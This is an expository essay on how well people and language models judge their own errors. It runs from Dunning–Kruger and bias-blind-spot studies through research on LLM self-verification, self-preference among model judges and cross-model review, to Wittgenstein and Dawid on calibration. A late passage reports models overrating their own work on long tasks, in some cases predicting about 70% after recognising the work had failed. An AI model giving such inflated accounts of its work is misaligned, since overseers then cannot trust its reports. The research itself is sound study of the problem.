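Other researchers have looked for signs of the Dunning–Kruger effect that noise and bias alone wouldn't produce. If weaker people really have less insight, their self-ratings should be more scattered than stronger people's, or should track their performance less closely. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, tested 281 people, mostly students, for both signs. The older quartile method showed the effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but the newer tests gave only some support for it, and only for verbal intelligence. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, ran two studies of creative thinking with 742 people in total. They also found the effect consistently with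 the quartile method but not with the newer tests.

### Measuring insight directly

All these studies rely on people's overall ratings of themselves, which are hard to interpret. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) instead measured how well people judged each of their answers. They registered their main analyses before collecting data, and obtained 151 valid datasets, mostly from Edinburgh students. Participants were shown three-by-three grids of shapes with one shape missing, and chose between two candidates for the gap. They attempted 48 of these puzzles to establish their skill, then another 90, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. At the end they estimated their overall score and rank.

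The familiar pattern appeared, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and overestimation of rank. The confidence ratings told a different story from the dual-burden account:

| Measure from the confidence ratings | Correlation with performance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-$d'$ | 0.66 | Weaker performers' ratings drew on less information |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −0.13 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.05) | No sign that they used their information less well |
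| Average confidence, weighting right and wrong answers equally | 0.30 | They were less confident than strong performers |

The weakest performers gave an average confidence rating of about 2.3, roughly what the best performers gave to the answers they got wrong.

McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributed to the overestimation. Nearly all of it came from the scores. Weak and strong performers gave fairly similar estimates of their rank, so the gap between their estimated and actual rank depended mostly on how well they had done. Differences in metacognition slightly reduced the effect.

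The result for efficiency is less certain than the others. Rahnev's tests showed that M-ratios are noisy even with 400 trials per person, and McIntosh and colleagues had only 90. That much noise can hide a real correlation. The ratio also falls slightly on easier tasks, which could mask a small advantage for skilled people.

However, there is evidence that weaker performers are worse at judging whether their answers are right. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people in each. They modelled people as Bayesians who start with a belief about their ability and update it after each question, with some chance $\epsilon$ of misjudging whether they got the question right. Even if $\epsilon$ is the same for everyone, the model predicts that the weakest performers will overestimate themselves,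 because people's starting beliefs pull their estimates towards the middle. But a version in which weaker performers have a larger $\epsilon$ fitted the data better.

Both studies support one part of the dual-burden idea, that people with less skill are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones because they have less information. McIntosh and colleagues found no evidence for two stronger claims, that unskilled people make poorer use of the information they have and that they are especially confident. The studies' results still differ on how much the lack of information contributes to the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

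McIntosh and colleagues allow for an exception when people misunderstand the task and consistently follow a wrong rule, as many probably did with the cards. Another example comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a 2021 study of this test, found that people who gave more of these tempting wrong answers were more overconfident. People who are guessing usually have some sense that they are, but people who give the tempting answer feel that they know it.

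### How well do self-ratings match performance?

Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering abilities from sport to language learning, and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their ability and their measured performance. If both measures are normally distributed, the person who rates herself higher in a pair is actually better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

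How accurately people assess themselves depends on the ability. In an earlier meta-analysis of 41 studies, cited by Hofer and colleagues, self-assessed and measured intelligence correlated at 0.33, and people judged their numerical ability more accurately than their general intelligence. Having just done the task may also help. McIntosh's participants estimated their rank after 90 puzzles, and their estimates correlated with their performance at 0.43.

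A low correlation doesn't show that people think too highly of themselves. Hofer's participants rated their intelligence as above average, and their test scores were above average as well.

Doctors don't seem to be much better at judging their own ability than other people. Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies that compared physicians' self-assessments with outside measures of their competence. Of 20 comparisons, 13 found little or no relationship, or an inverse one. In several studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones judged themselves least accurately. *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports a similar result for trainee surgeons removing gallbladders. The best and worst quarters of the trainees performed differently but rated themselves about the same. So our tired doctor's own impression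 is weak evidence of whether she is a good diagnostician.

### The bias blind spot

People also have trouble judging whether they are biased. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described several common biases to students, who rated themselves as less prone to them than the average American. The researchers called this tendency the bias blind spot. In another of their studies, people rated themselves as better than average and then read that most people do this. Most still said their own ratings were accurate or even too modest.

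Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by what they do but themselves by introspection. A manager who favours applicants from her old university can search her thoughts for favouritism and find only reasons to think these applicants were stronger. Introspection won't reveal a bias that works without her noticing, and she may take finding none as evidence that she was fair.

Some people really are less biased than average, so West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) measured both how far people fell for several standard biases and how biased they thought they were. People with smaller blind spots were no better at avoiding the biases, and those with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots. Experience may not shrink the blind spot either. In a survey described in *Biases in ecological research*, scientists thought their own studies were less at risk of bias than other people's,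 and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones. But the survey didn't measure actual bias, and senior scientists might have had better reason to trust their work.

The blind spot depends partly on how researchers ask about it. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, found the blind spot in two large studies, but in a third it faded when people made predictions about themselves and others at the same time. Making both judgements together may remind people that they have no particular reason to treat themselves as an exception.

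### Kornblith on reflection

In *On Reflection* (2012), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that findings like these undermine a view many philosophers hold, that we should reflect on our beliefs because those formed without reflection may be unreliable. Reflection also produces beliefs, such as the belief that our reasons were good, and these may be unreliable too. If we have to check every belief that might be unreliable, we also have to check the results of reflection, then check that check, and so on without end. If we may stop once we reach a reliable process, then a reliable process that involves no reflection should also be good enough.

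Kornblith adds that reflection is often unreliable. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited its quality, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Reflection of this kind makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

Ernest Sosa replies that reflection lets a person weigh conflicting reasons together, instead of leaving the outcome to whichever automatic process prevails. A doctor whose first impression and lab results point to different diseases needs some way to balance them. Kornblith answers that people and animals balance conflicting information all the time without reflecting on it.

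We can also defend reflection while accepting everything Kornblith says about fallibility. A second fallible look is useful if its mistakes differ from those of the first, as with two looks at the moving dots. Kornblith could agree, because this argument gives reflection no special authority. The more the errors overlap, the less the second look helps, and several experiments have tried to reduce that overlap.

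### Asking yourself again later

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second, different guess to each question, without having warned people that they would. 255 people guessed again immediately, and the other 173 did so three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 471 students who guessed again immediately and 140 who waited.

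The averages they report are enough to work out how much the errors overlapped. If the two guesses miss by $e_1$ and $e_2$, their average misses by $(e_1+e_2)/2$. Write $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_{both}$ for the mean squared errors of the first guess, the second guess and their average. Squaring and rearranging gives the mean product of the two errors:

$$\overline{e_1e_2}=\frac{4M_{both}-M_1-M_2}{2}.$$

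Dividing this by $\sqrt{M_1M_2}$ gives a measure of overlap. It is 1 if the two guesses always miss by the same amount in the same direction, and 0 if their errors are as likely to cancel as to add up.

| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Improvement on first guess | Overlap of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% | 0.70 |
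| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% | 0.55 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% | 0.80 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% | 0.69 |

In every group, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, but replacing the first guess with the second would have reduced accuracy on average.

Waiting reduced the overlap in both experiments, but only the original found a clear increase in the improvement on the first guess. In the replication, people who waited made second guesses that were a good deal worse than their first, which cancelled much of the advantage. The replication also recruited its two groups separately and tested one in a laboratory and the other online, so differences between them may not be due to the delay alone.

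Even the original benefit was small compared with that of asking someone else. Vul and Pashler estimated that a second guess made immediately helps about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later about a third as much.

### Looking for reasons you might be wrong

Instead of waiting, people can deliberately think differently when they check a judgement again. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) recruited students with strong views on capital punishment and showed them two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting it doesn't. Students usually found more faults in the study that contradicted their views, and came away with stronger views. Telling them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no real difference. The bias largely disappeared among students who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study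 the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

The contrast between the two instructions fits the bias blind spot. Students who think they are already being fair see nothing to change when someone tells them to be fair, but considering the opposite gives them something specific to do.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether writing down reasons makes people's confidence more accurate. People chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and stated how likely they were to be right. Some had to write down a reason for their answer, some a reason against it, and some one of each. Only writing a reason against it improved the match between confidence and accuracy, and the improvement was modest. People had probably already thought of reasons for their answer, so asking for another added little.

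Asking people for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten saw the actual outcome as more predictable, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that other outcomes were unlikely.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009) combined considering the opposite with averaging. Students estimated the dates of historical events. Half of them were then told to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new one. Averaging the two estimates reduced error by about 4% for these students, and by less than 1% for those who were only asked to estimate again.

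Newer results are mixed. *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda, 2023) compared these instructions with plain repetition and with a method the paper proposes, in which people estimate what the general public would answer. In an experiment with about 450 people, averaging each person's estimates reduced the mean squared error by about 44 points for those who assumed they were wrong and 16 for those who just repeated the task. In a laboratory experiment with about 28 people per group, repeating the task did better, with a reduction of about 42 points compared with 23 for assuming they were wrong. Estimating the public's answer did best in both experiments, with reductions of about 53 and 97 points, and took people less time than finding fault with their own estimates. The differences between methods were often too small to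 rule out chance.

In the laboratory experiment, people also gave a final answer, which didn't have to be the average. Those who had assumed they were wrong were no more accurate at the end than at the start, but their average confidence rose from about 40 to 47, a similar increase to that in the other groups. Even self-criticism can leave people feeling that they have checked their answer thoroughly.

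These methods also require a person's own guesses to vary. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. At first, averaging a person's own estimates helped. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate, but each person's estimates were so similar that averaging them no longer helped, although averaging the estimates of different people still did.

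## Can language models catch their own errors?

People gain little from rechecking an answer unless they make different mistakes the second time. The same is true of language models, which can review an answer in seconds and as often as asked.

### Reading a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) lists three common ways to measure a model's confidence in an answer. Researchers can use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

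Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. A model may strongly favour Paris as the answer but give similar probabilities to "Paris" and "It's Paris". When a model states its confidence as a number, it generates that number as text, and the number isn't guaranteed to reflect the token probabilities. Agreement between repeated answers measures consistency, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time, as one of the models trained by Hedna and colleagues did.

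Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They record the activations at a chosen point and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict something from them, such as whether the model's answer is right. They need examples with known results to train the probe.

In self-verification, the model gets the question and its own earlier answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. This is internal monitoring, because the model receives no new information about the question.

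### From "cannot" to "sometimes"

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they revised it without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Critics also pointed out that some earlier successes had relied on access to the correct answers. For example, if an experimenter asks for a revision only when an answer is wrong, the model has no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

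In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) told eight open models which of their answers were wrong. The models then looked for the first faulty step in their reasoning and started again from there, which produced gains of 15% to 31%. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models fail to correct themselves largely because they don't notice that an answer is wrong.

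Stav and colleagues retested self-correction on five newer models without giving them any such help. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Another was to answer hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which the models changed their answers.

| Model | Formulas: wrong to right | Formulas: right to wrong | Multiple choice: wrong to right | Multiple choice: right to wrong |
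|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

A model can check a proposed solution to a formula by substituting the values, so it rarely rejects a correct one. On the multiple-choice questions, two of the five models made more answers wrong than they corrected. Gemini 3 Pro solved 97% of the formulas before revision and all of them afterwards.

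Many newer models also check themselves before they give their first answer, so a separate check afterwards has less to add. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". They found such phrases in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

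### A signal stored just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied self-verification by giving 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model that answers such questions briefly, without working through them first. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it its answer again, and it judged whether the answer was correct and gave a second one. They always took the most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't explain a changed answer.

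The model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. So in every 1,000 answers, it would approve about 740 of the 755 right ones and 167 of the 245 wrong ones. An approved answer would have an 82% chance of being right, not much better than the 75.5% for all answers. The model would reject only about 93 answers, but 84% of those would be wrong.

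The model nearly always changed a wrong answer after rejecting it. It also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. In both cases, the new answer was right only about a third of the time.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which wrong answers the model would reject, to find out what its verdict depends on. The probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted this about as well as chance (AUC 0.48). The model's stated confidence did better (0.74), and a probe using activations at the line break just after the answer did best (0.96).

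A language model like Gemma processes text from left to right. At the line break between an answer and a request to check it, the model can use the question and the answer, but not the request. So it has already evaluated the answer by the time it reaches the request.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a second-order model of confidence, arguing that a first-order system would have no basis for calling its own answer wrong. That argument is too strong for open-ended questions, where the most likely of hundreds of possible answers might have a probability of only 20%. A system without a second signal could then correctly conclude that its answer was probably wrong. Better evidence for a separate signal is that the model's stated confidence and activations predict which errors it rejects, while token probabilities do not.

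These AUCs measure how well each signal predicts the model's verdict, which is often mistaken. Token probabilities were slightly better than stated confidence at predicting whether the first answer was right, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.74. A probe that predicts the verdict almost perfectly will miss most of the errors that the model approves.

The activations also contain some information about which errors the model can fix. For the 856 wrong answers the model changed, its activations predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUC of 0.61, while its outward signals did no better than chance. The prediction was more accurate for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77), and for Gemma on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.86).

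A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses this signal, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the representation of the answer with averages on 1,000 questions, which reduced the model's sensitivity to errors ($d'$) from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring them just after the answer, around the middle of the network, recovered 74% of the lost sensitivity. Restoring them at some later positions recovered nothing, although probes could detect the signal there too.

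In another test, the researchers left the answer intact and erased the activations just after it. This had almost no effect. Erasing the activations at the answer's last token did much more damage, and erasing both did the most. At one layer, $d'$ was 0.82 with only the last token erased and 0.31 with both erased. The network seems to store the error signal in both places, so the signal after the answer is enough to support error detection but isn't essential. The restored activations may also carry information about what the answer was, which later layers could use to judge it again.

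### When the check repeats the mistake

Gemma's approval was weak evidence that an answer was right, and on medical images a model's approval can mean almost nothing. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open image-and-text models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a new session, judged whether the answer was correct. The models approved 71% of their wrong answers, and nearly half of all their verdicts were mistaken.

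Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five, without information about which model had written them. After adjusting for differences in how often models approve answers and how convincing their errors are, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of a model approving a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. For example, a model that approved half of comparable errors from other models would approve about 70% of its own at the low end of this range and 90% at the high end.

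A model might approve wrong answers because it relies too little on the image. To test this, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one. The model still approved about 66% of the wrong answers it had approved before, and 70% of the correct ones. The image affected some verdicts, but its effect did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The proposed answer might also have influenced the model, so the researchers hid it and had the model solve the problem from scratch. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time.

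Narrower checks worked better. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model solves the problem again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers disagree, the model writes a neutral question about the visible difference between them. For instance, if one answer puts a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, it could ask which side the shadow is on. In a new session, the model looks at the image and answers this question without seeing either diagnosis. The original answer stands only if this observation supports it.

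The second solution is used only to choose the question, so it doesn't count as a vote against the first. Looking for one visible feature is also a different task from answering the original question, so the model may get it right even if it would repeat its mistake on the original question. When Jin and colleagues removed the step that finds the difference, the share of wrong answers that were approved rose from 53% to 72% in a smaller test.

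The table below averages their results over all six models and five collections. The share of right answers approved is calculated from the error rates they report. The last column is the share of right answers approved divided by the share of wrong answers approved. An approval should multiply the odds that an answer is right by this ratio.

| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Effect of approval on the odds |
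|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is correct | 84% | 73% | × 1.15 |
| Solve again with the answer hidden, then compare | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 |
| Describe the image first, then judge the answer | 74% | 59% | × 1.26 |
| Ask a narrow question about the image | 62% | 40% | × 1.57 |

Solving the problem again is the least informative of these methods, even though the model doesn't see its first answer. Narrow questions are the most informative, but they lead the model to reject many more right answers. When Jin and colleagues used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds of revision, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checks but was almost unchanged, at 41.3%, with narrow ones. On the collection of expert-level questions, narrow checks were no better overall than simply asking the model whether its answer was right, perhaps because looking more closely at an image can't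 supply missing medical knowledge.

### Favouritism or shared ignorance?

A model may overlook more of its own errors than of other models' errors without favouring its own work. All of its own errors are on questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. A student marking exams would overlook more of her own mistakes for the same reason, even if she didn't recognise her own paper.

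Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate the two explanations. In earlier experiments, a model compared its own wrong answer with a better one and often chose its own. They replaced the model's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the model chooses that answer just as often, the cause is its difficulty with the question, because neither answer is its own.

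On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that four earlier studies had measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some favouritism remained. Gemma 2 9B, for example, still preferred its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points on one set of open-ended questions. Most of the models were older, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics step by step, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of two other models. This could reflect a bias towards its own work, or Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them.

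Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes one study that links it to models' ability to recognise their own writing. Another study attributes it to familiarity, since judges seem to prefer text they find predictable.

Other errors go uncorrected even though the model has the knowledge to fix them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often corrected an error in someone else's text but not the same error in their own output. The "blind spot" rate, which measures this difference, was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), it averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models seem not to start checking unless prompted. Ignorance can't explain these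 failures, and it would be surprising if one word could remove a real preference.

These causes need different remedies. A prompt to reconsider may be enough if the model already has the knowledge it needs. Hiding the author's name might reduce favouritism. Neither will help if the author and the checker lack the same knowledge, which makes a checker with different knowledge necessary.

### Is it better to ask another model?

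Lu and colleagues compared self-checks with checks by other models, using 37 open models and nine kinds of task. Suppose a model keeps producing answers until a checker approves one. In the long run, the chance that the approved answer is right depends on how reliable the checker's approvals are. They call the improvement the verifier gain:

$$\text{gain}=P(\text{right}\mid\text{approved})-P(\text{right}).$$

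For Gemma's trivia answers, the gain would be about 82% minus 75.5%, or about six percentage points. A checker that approved everything would have a gain of zero, however accurate the original model was.

Self-checks produced the smallest gains. Checks by other models from the same family, which usually share much of their training, produced somewhat larger gains, and checks by models from other families produced the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. The more similar a checker's own solutions were to those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it approved.

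Choosing a model from another family reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied pairs of models that judged the same claims, using probes to read verdicts from their activations. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If two checkers each approve a false claim with probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both will approve it with probability

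$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

Two independent checkers that each approve 20% of false claims would both approve 4% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would approve 9.8%. Using models from different families lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share to 8.2%, which removes only about a quarter of the extra mistakes that the correlation causes.

### Where is checking easier than producing?

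In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between producing an answer and checking one. In computational tasks such as Sudoku, finding a solution can take far more work than confirming it. In factual tasks, a model may recognise a fact it can't recall, as people do with names. In aesthetic tasks, a model may recognise that another model's writing is better than its own without being able to match it.

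Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from checking in Sudoku, logical formulas and school mathematics. Gains were smaller for questions about common sense, science and social science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Matrix multiplication is also computational, but there was no shortcut for checking the result.

Facts can still be easier to check than to produce. When Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, the models learned to recognise each fact before they could state it. When the models then trained on other material, they lost the ability to state the facts sooner than the ability to recognise them. However, when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models only on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but often judged both versions correct.

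GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If they ask the model about each score separately, and its two answers are independent, it will accept only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both scores or neither.

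This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could catch 88% of its own mistakes, because Bob's wrong score came from outside the model, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it already rated as likely. This can make a large difference. Gemma's $d'$ was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 when it judged plausible wrong answers that the researchers supplied, and 5.08 when the supplied answers were unrelated to the question.

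### Frontier models

In studies of more capable models, self-checks sometimes help, but the results depend heavily on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 competition problems, then review their own programs and each other's. The reviewer could rewrite a program but couldn't run it. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

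| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reviewing its own programs, fixing 21 that had failed and breaking six that had passed. Claude fixed three of its own and broke three. Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's worse, so a different reviewer isn't always better than a self-check. Even after Claude's review, GPT-5.5's programs did slightly worse than the ones Claude wrote itself.

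Reviewers may do worse because the draft influences them. In experiments described in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), the stronger model in a pair gave the same final answer as the weaker one on 42% of questions when it worked alone and 58% when it reviewed the weaker model's answers.

Different reviewers can still be useful together if they find different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by a Claude model. One review by that Claude model and one by another model together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the Claude model found 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4's ability may have mattered more than its difference from Claude. The evidence is also weak because Song couldn't confirm that the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

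Models can greatly overestimate or underestimate how well they have done on long tasks. *AgentTime* (2026) had models build software and then predict their scores on tests they couldn't see. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points and predicted high scores even for failed projects. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, but Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. On one project, two models realised that the work had gone badly but still predicted scores of around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

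Reasoning for longer doesn't necessarily help language models catch their errors. Davidson and colleagues found that it made no meaningful difference to how well OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models recalled or checked facts. It did make the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. On questions about stock prices, models from both companies were over 90% accurate, but they got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as chance would predict.

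A checker can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check other AI systems' work. GPT-6 Astra did best, but every model's programs were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work, and none accepted more than about 70% of valid solutions. These weren't self-checks, but the results show that frontier models aren't too lenient in every setting.

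The instructions for a check can matter almost as much as the choice of model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested models on AI-written proofs of Olympiad problems that human experts had graded. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88% and the weakest open model 77%. The open models sometimes repeated a proof's faulty reasoning, or filled a gap in the argument themselves and then approved the proof. The researchers used this tendency to fill gaps in one instruction, which told the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

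Naik and colleagues found 12 such instructions that together led one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to identify 137 of 140 errors. With the strictest instruction alone, it identified only 108. Some of the instructions led the model to reject many correct proofs, so the researchers built a second set of 12 checks and accepted a proof only if it passed at least eight. With these checks, another open model, Qwen3.5-35B, improved from 76% to 85% on one collection of proofs. A single model can therefore catch more errors if it looks for them in several ways, although Naik and colleagues needed the experts' grades to learn which ways worked.

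## What does outside feedback supply that self-monitoring lacks?

A person or model working alone has no expert grades like those Naik and colleagues used. Two remarks in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) help explain why this matters, though people often read too much into them.

In one of Wittgenstein's examples, someone who isn't sure when his train leaves checks his memory by picturing the timetable. The picture comes from the memory he is trying to check, so it can't confirm that memory. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true. A second copy would reveal a misprint that affected only the first, but it would repeat the reporter's mistakes.

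The other remark is about a diarist who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. Nobody else can know what the sensation is, and he can't define "S" in words. He can only concentrate on the sensation and write the sign. When he writes "S" again the next day, is he using it correctly? In the translation used in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, Wittgenstein answers that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means we can't talk about "right" here.

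The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* argues that unless the diarist has established a use of "S" that doesn't depend on his impression of it, there is nothing for him to remember rightly or wrongly. It therefore rejects the view, held by many readers, that the problem is that nobody could correct him if he misremembered.

Our tired doctor's diagnosis can seem right to her and be wrong, because her patient either has an embolism or doesn't, whatever she thinks. The diary remark therefore doesn't apply to her, and the newspaper remark applies only to the extent that her second reading repeats the errors of her first.

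The remarks also don't show that an independent standard has to come from other people. Commentators disagree about whether Wittgenstein thought language was essentially social, but the encyclopedia argues that his reasoning allows for a castaway, alone from birth, who invents a language. The castaway can be wrong about the world around him because it doesn't depend on his impressions. An instrument can also supply a standard. Wittgenstein imagines the diarist finding that his blood pressure has risen whenever he writes "S". The sign then has a use that anyone can check, and it no longer matters whether the private feeling was the same each time.

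### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

A weather forecaster can check his forecasts against an independent standard, whether it rains, but he may already be certain how well they will match it. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that every coherent Bayesian forecaster has this certainty. Such a forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and he updates them by conditioning on what he observes.

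The forecaster starts with a fixed probability distribution over everything he might observe. Each day he gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing how all his earlier forecasts turned out. Someone then picks a set of test days. The rule for picking them can be anything, such as "days after rain" or "days when he said about 30%", provided that it uses only what he knew when he made the forecast. (If the rule could pick out the days that stayed dry, any forecaster would fail.) Among the test days up to day $k$, let $p_k$ be the proportion on which it rained and $\pi_k$ the average forecast. If the test days never run out, then

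$$P(p_k-\pi_k\to 0)=1,$$

where $P$ is the forecaster's own probability. Dawid's proof also assumes countable additivity, which extends the usual rule for adding probabilities to infinite lists of events, though he doubted that this affected the general conclusion.

The proof uses the gap between each outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and its forecast. Given what he knows, the forecaster expects this gap to average zero, or he would have given a different forecast. To him the gaps are like winnings from a series of small fair bets, and he is certain that their average will tend to zero in the long run.

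The theorem assumes nothing about the actual weather. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent, so he too is certain that he is calibrated, although his forecasts will probably be wrong within days.

A less extreme case, based on one of Dawid's, shows how a sensible forecaster can go wrong. The forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and that the days are otherwise independent. If he starts by treating every possible chance as equally likely, his forecast after $r$ rainy days out of $n$ is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose that in his town it rains on 60% of days that follow a rainy day and 10% of days that follow a dry one. It then rains on 20% of days overall, and his forecasts settle at 20%.

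| Test days | His long-run forecast | How often it rains | His initial probability that the two would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Days after rain | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Days after a dry day | 20% | 10% | 100% |

A forecaster who starts out giving no probability to the pattern that rain tends to follow rain will never learn it, even if he sees every outcome. His own beliefs rule out miscalibration, so only outcomes can reveal it. But outcomes won't correct him unless he is willing to question the assumptions he uses to interpret them.

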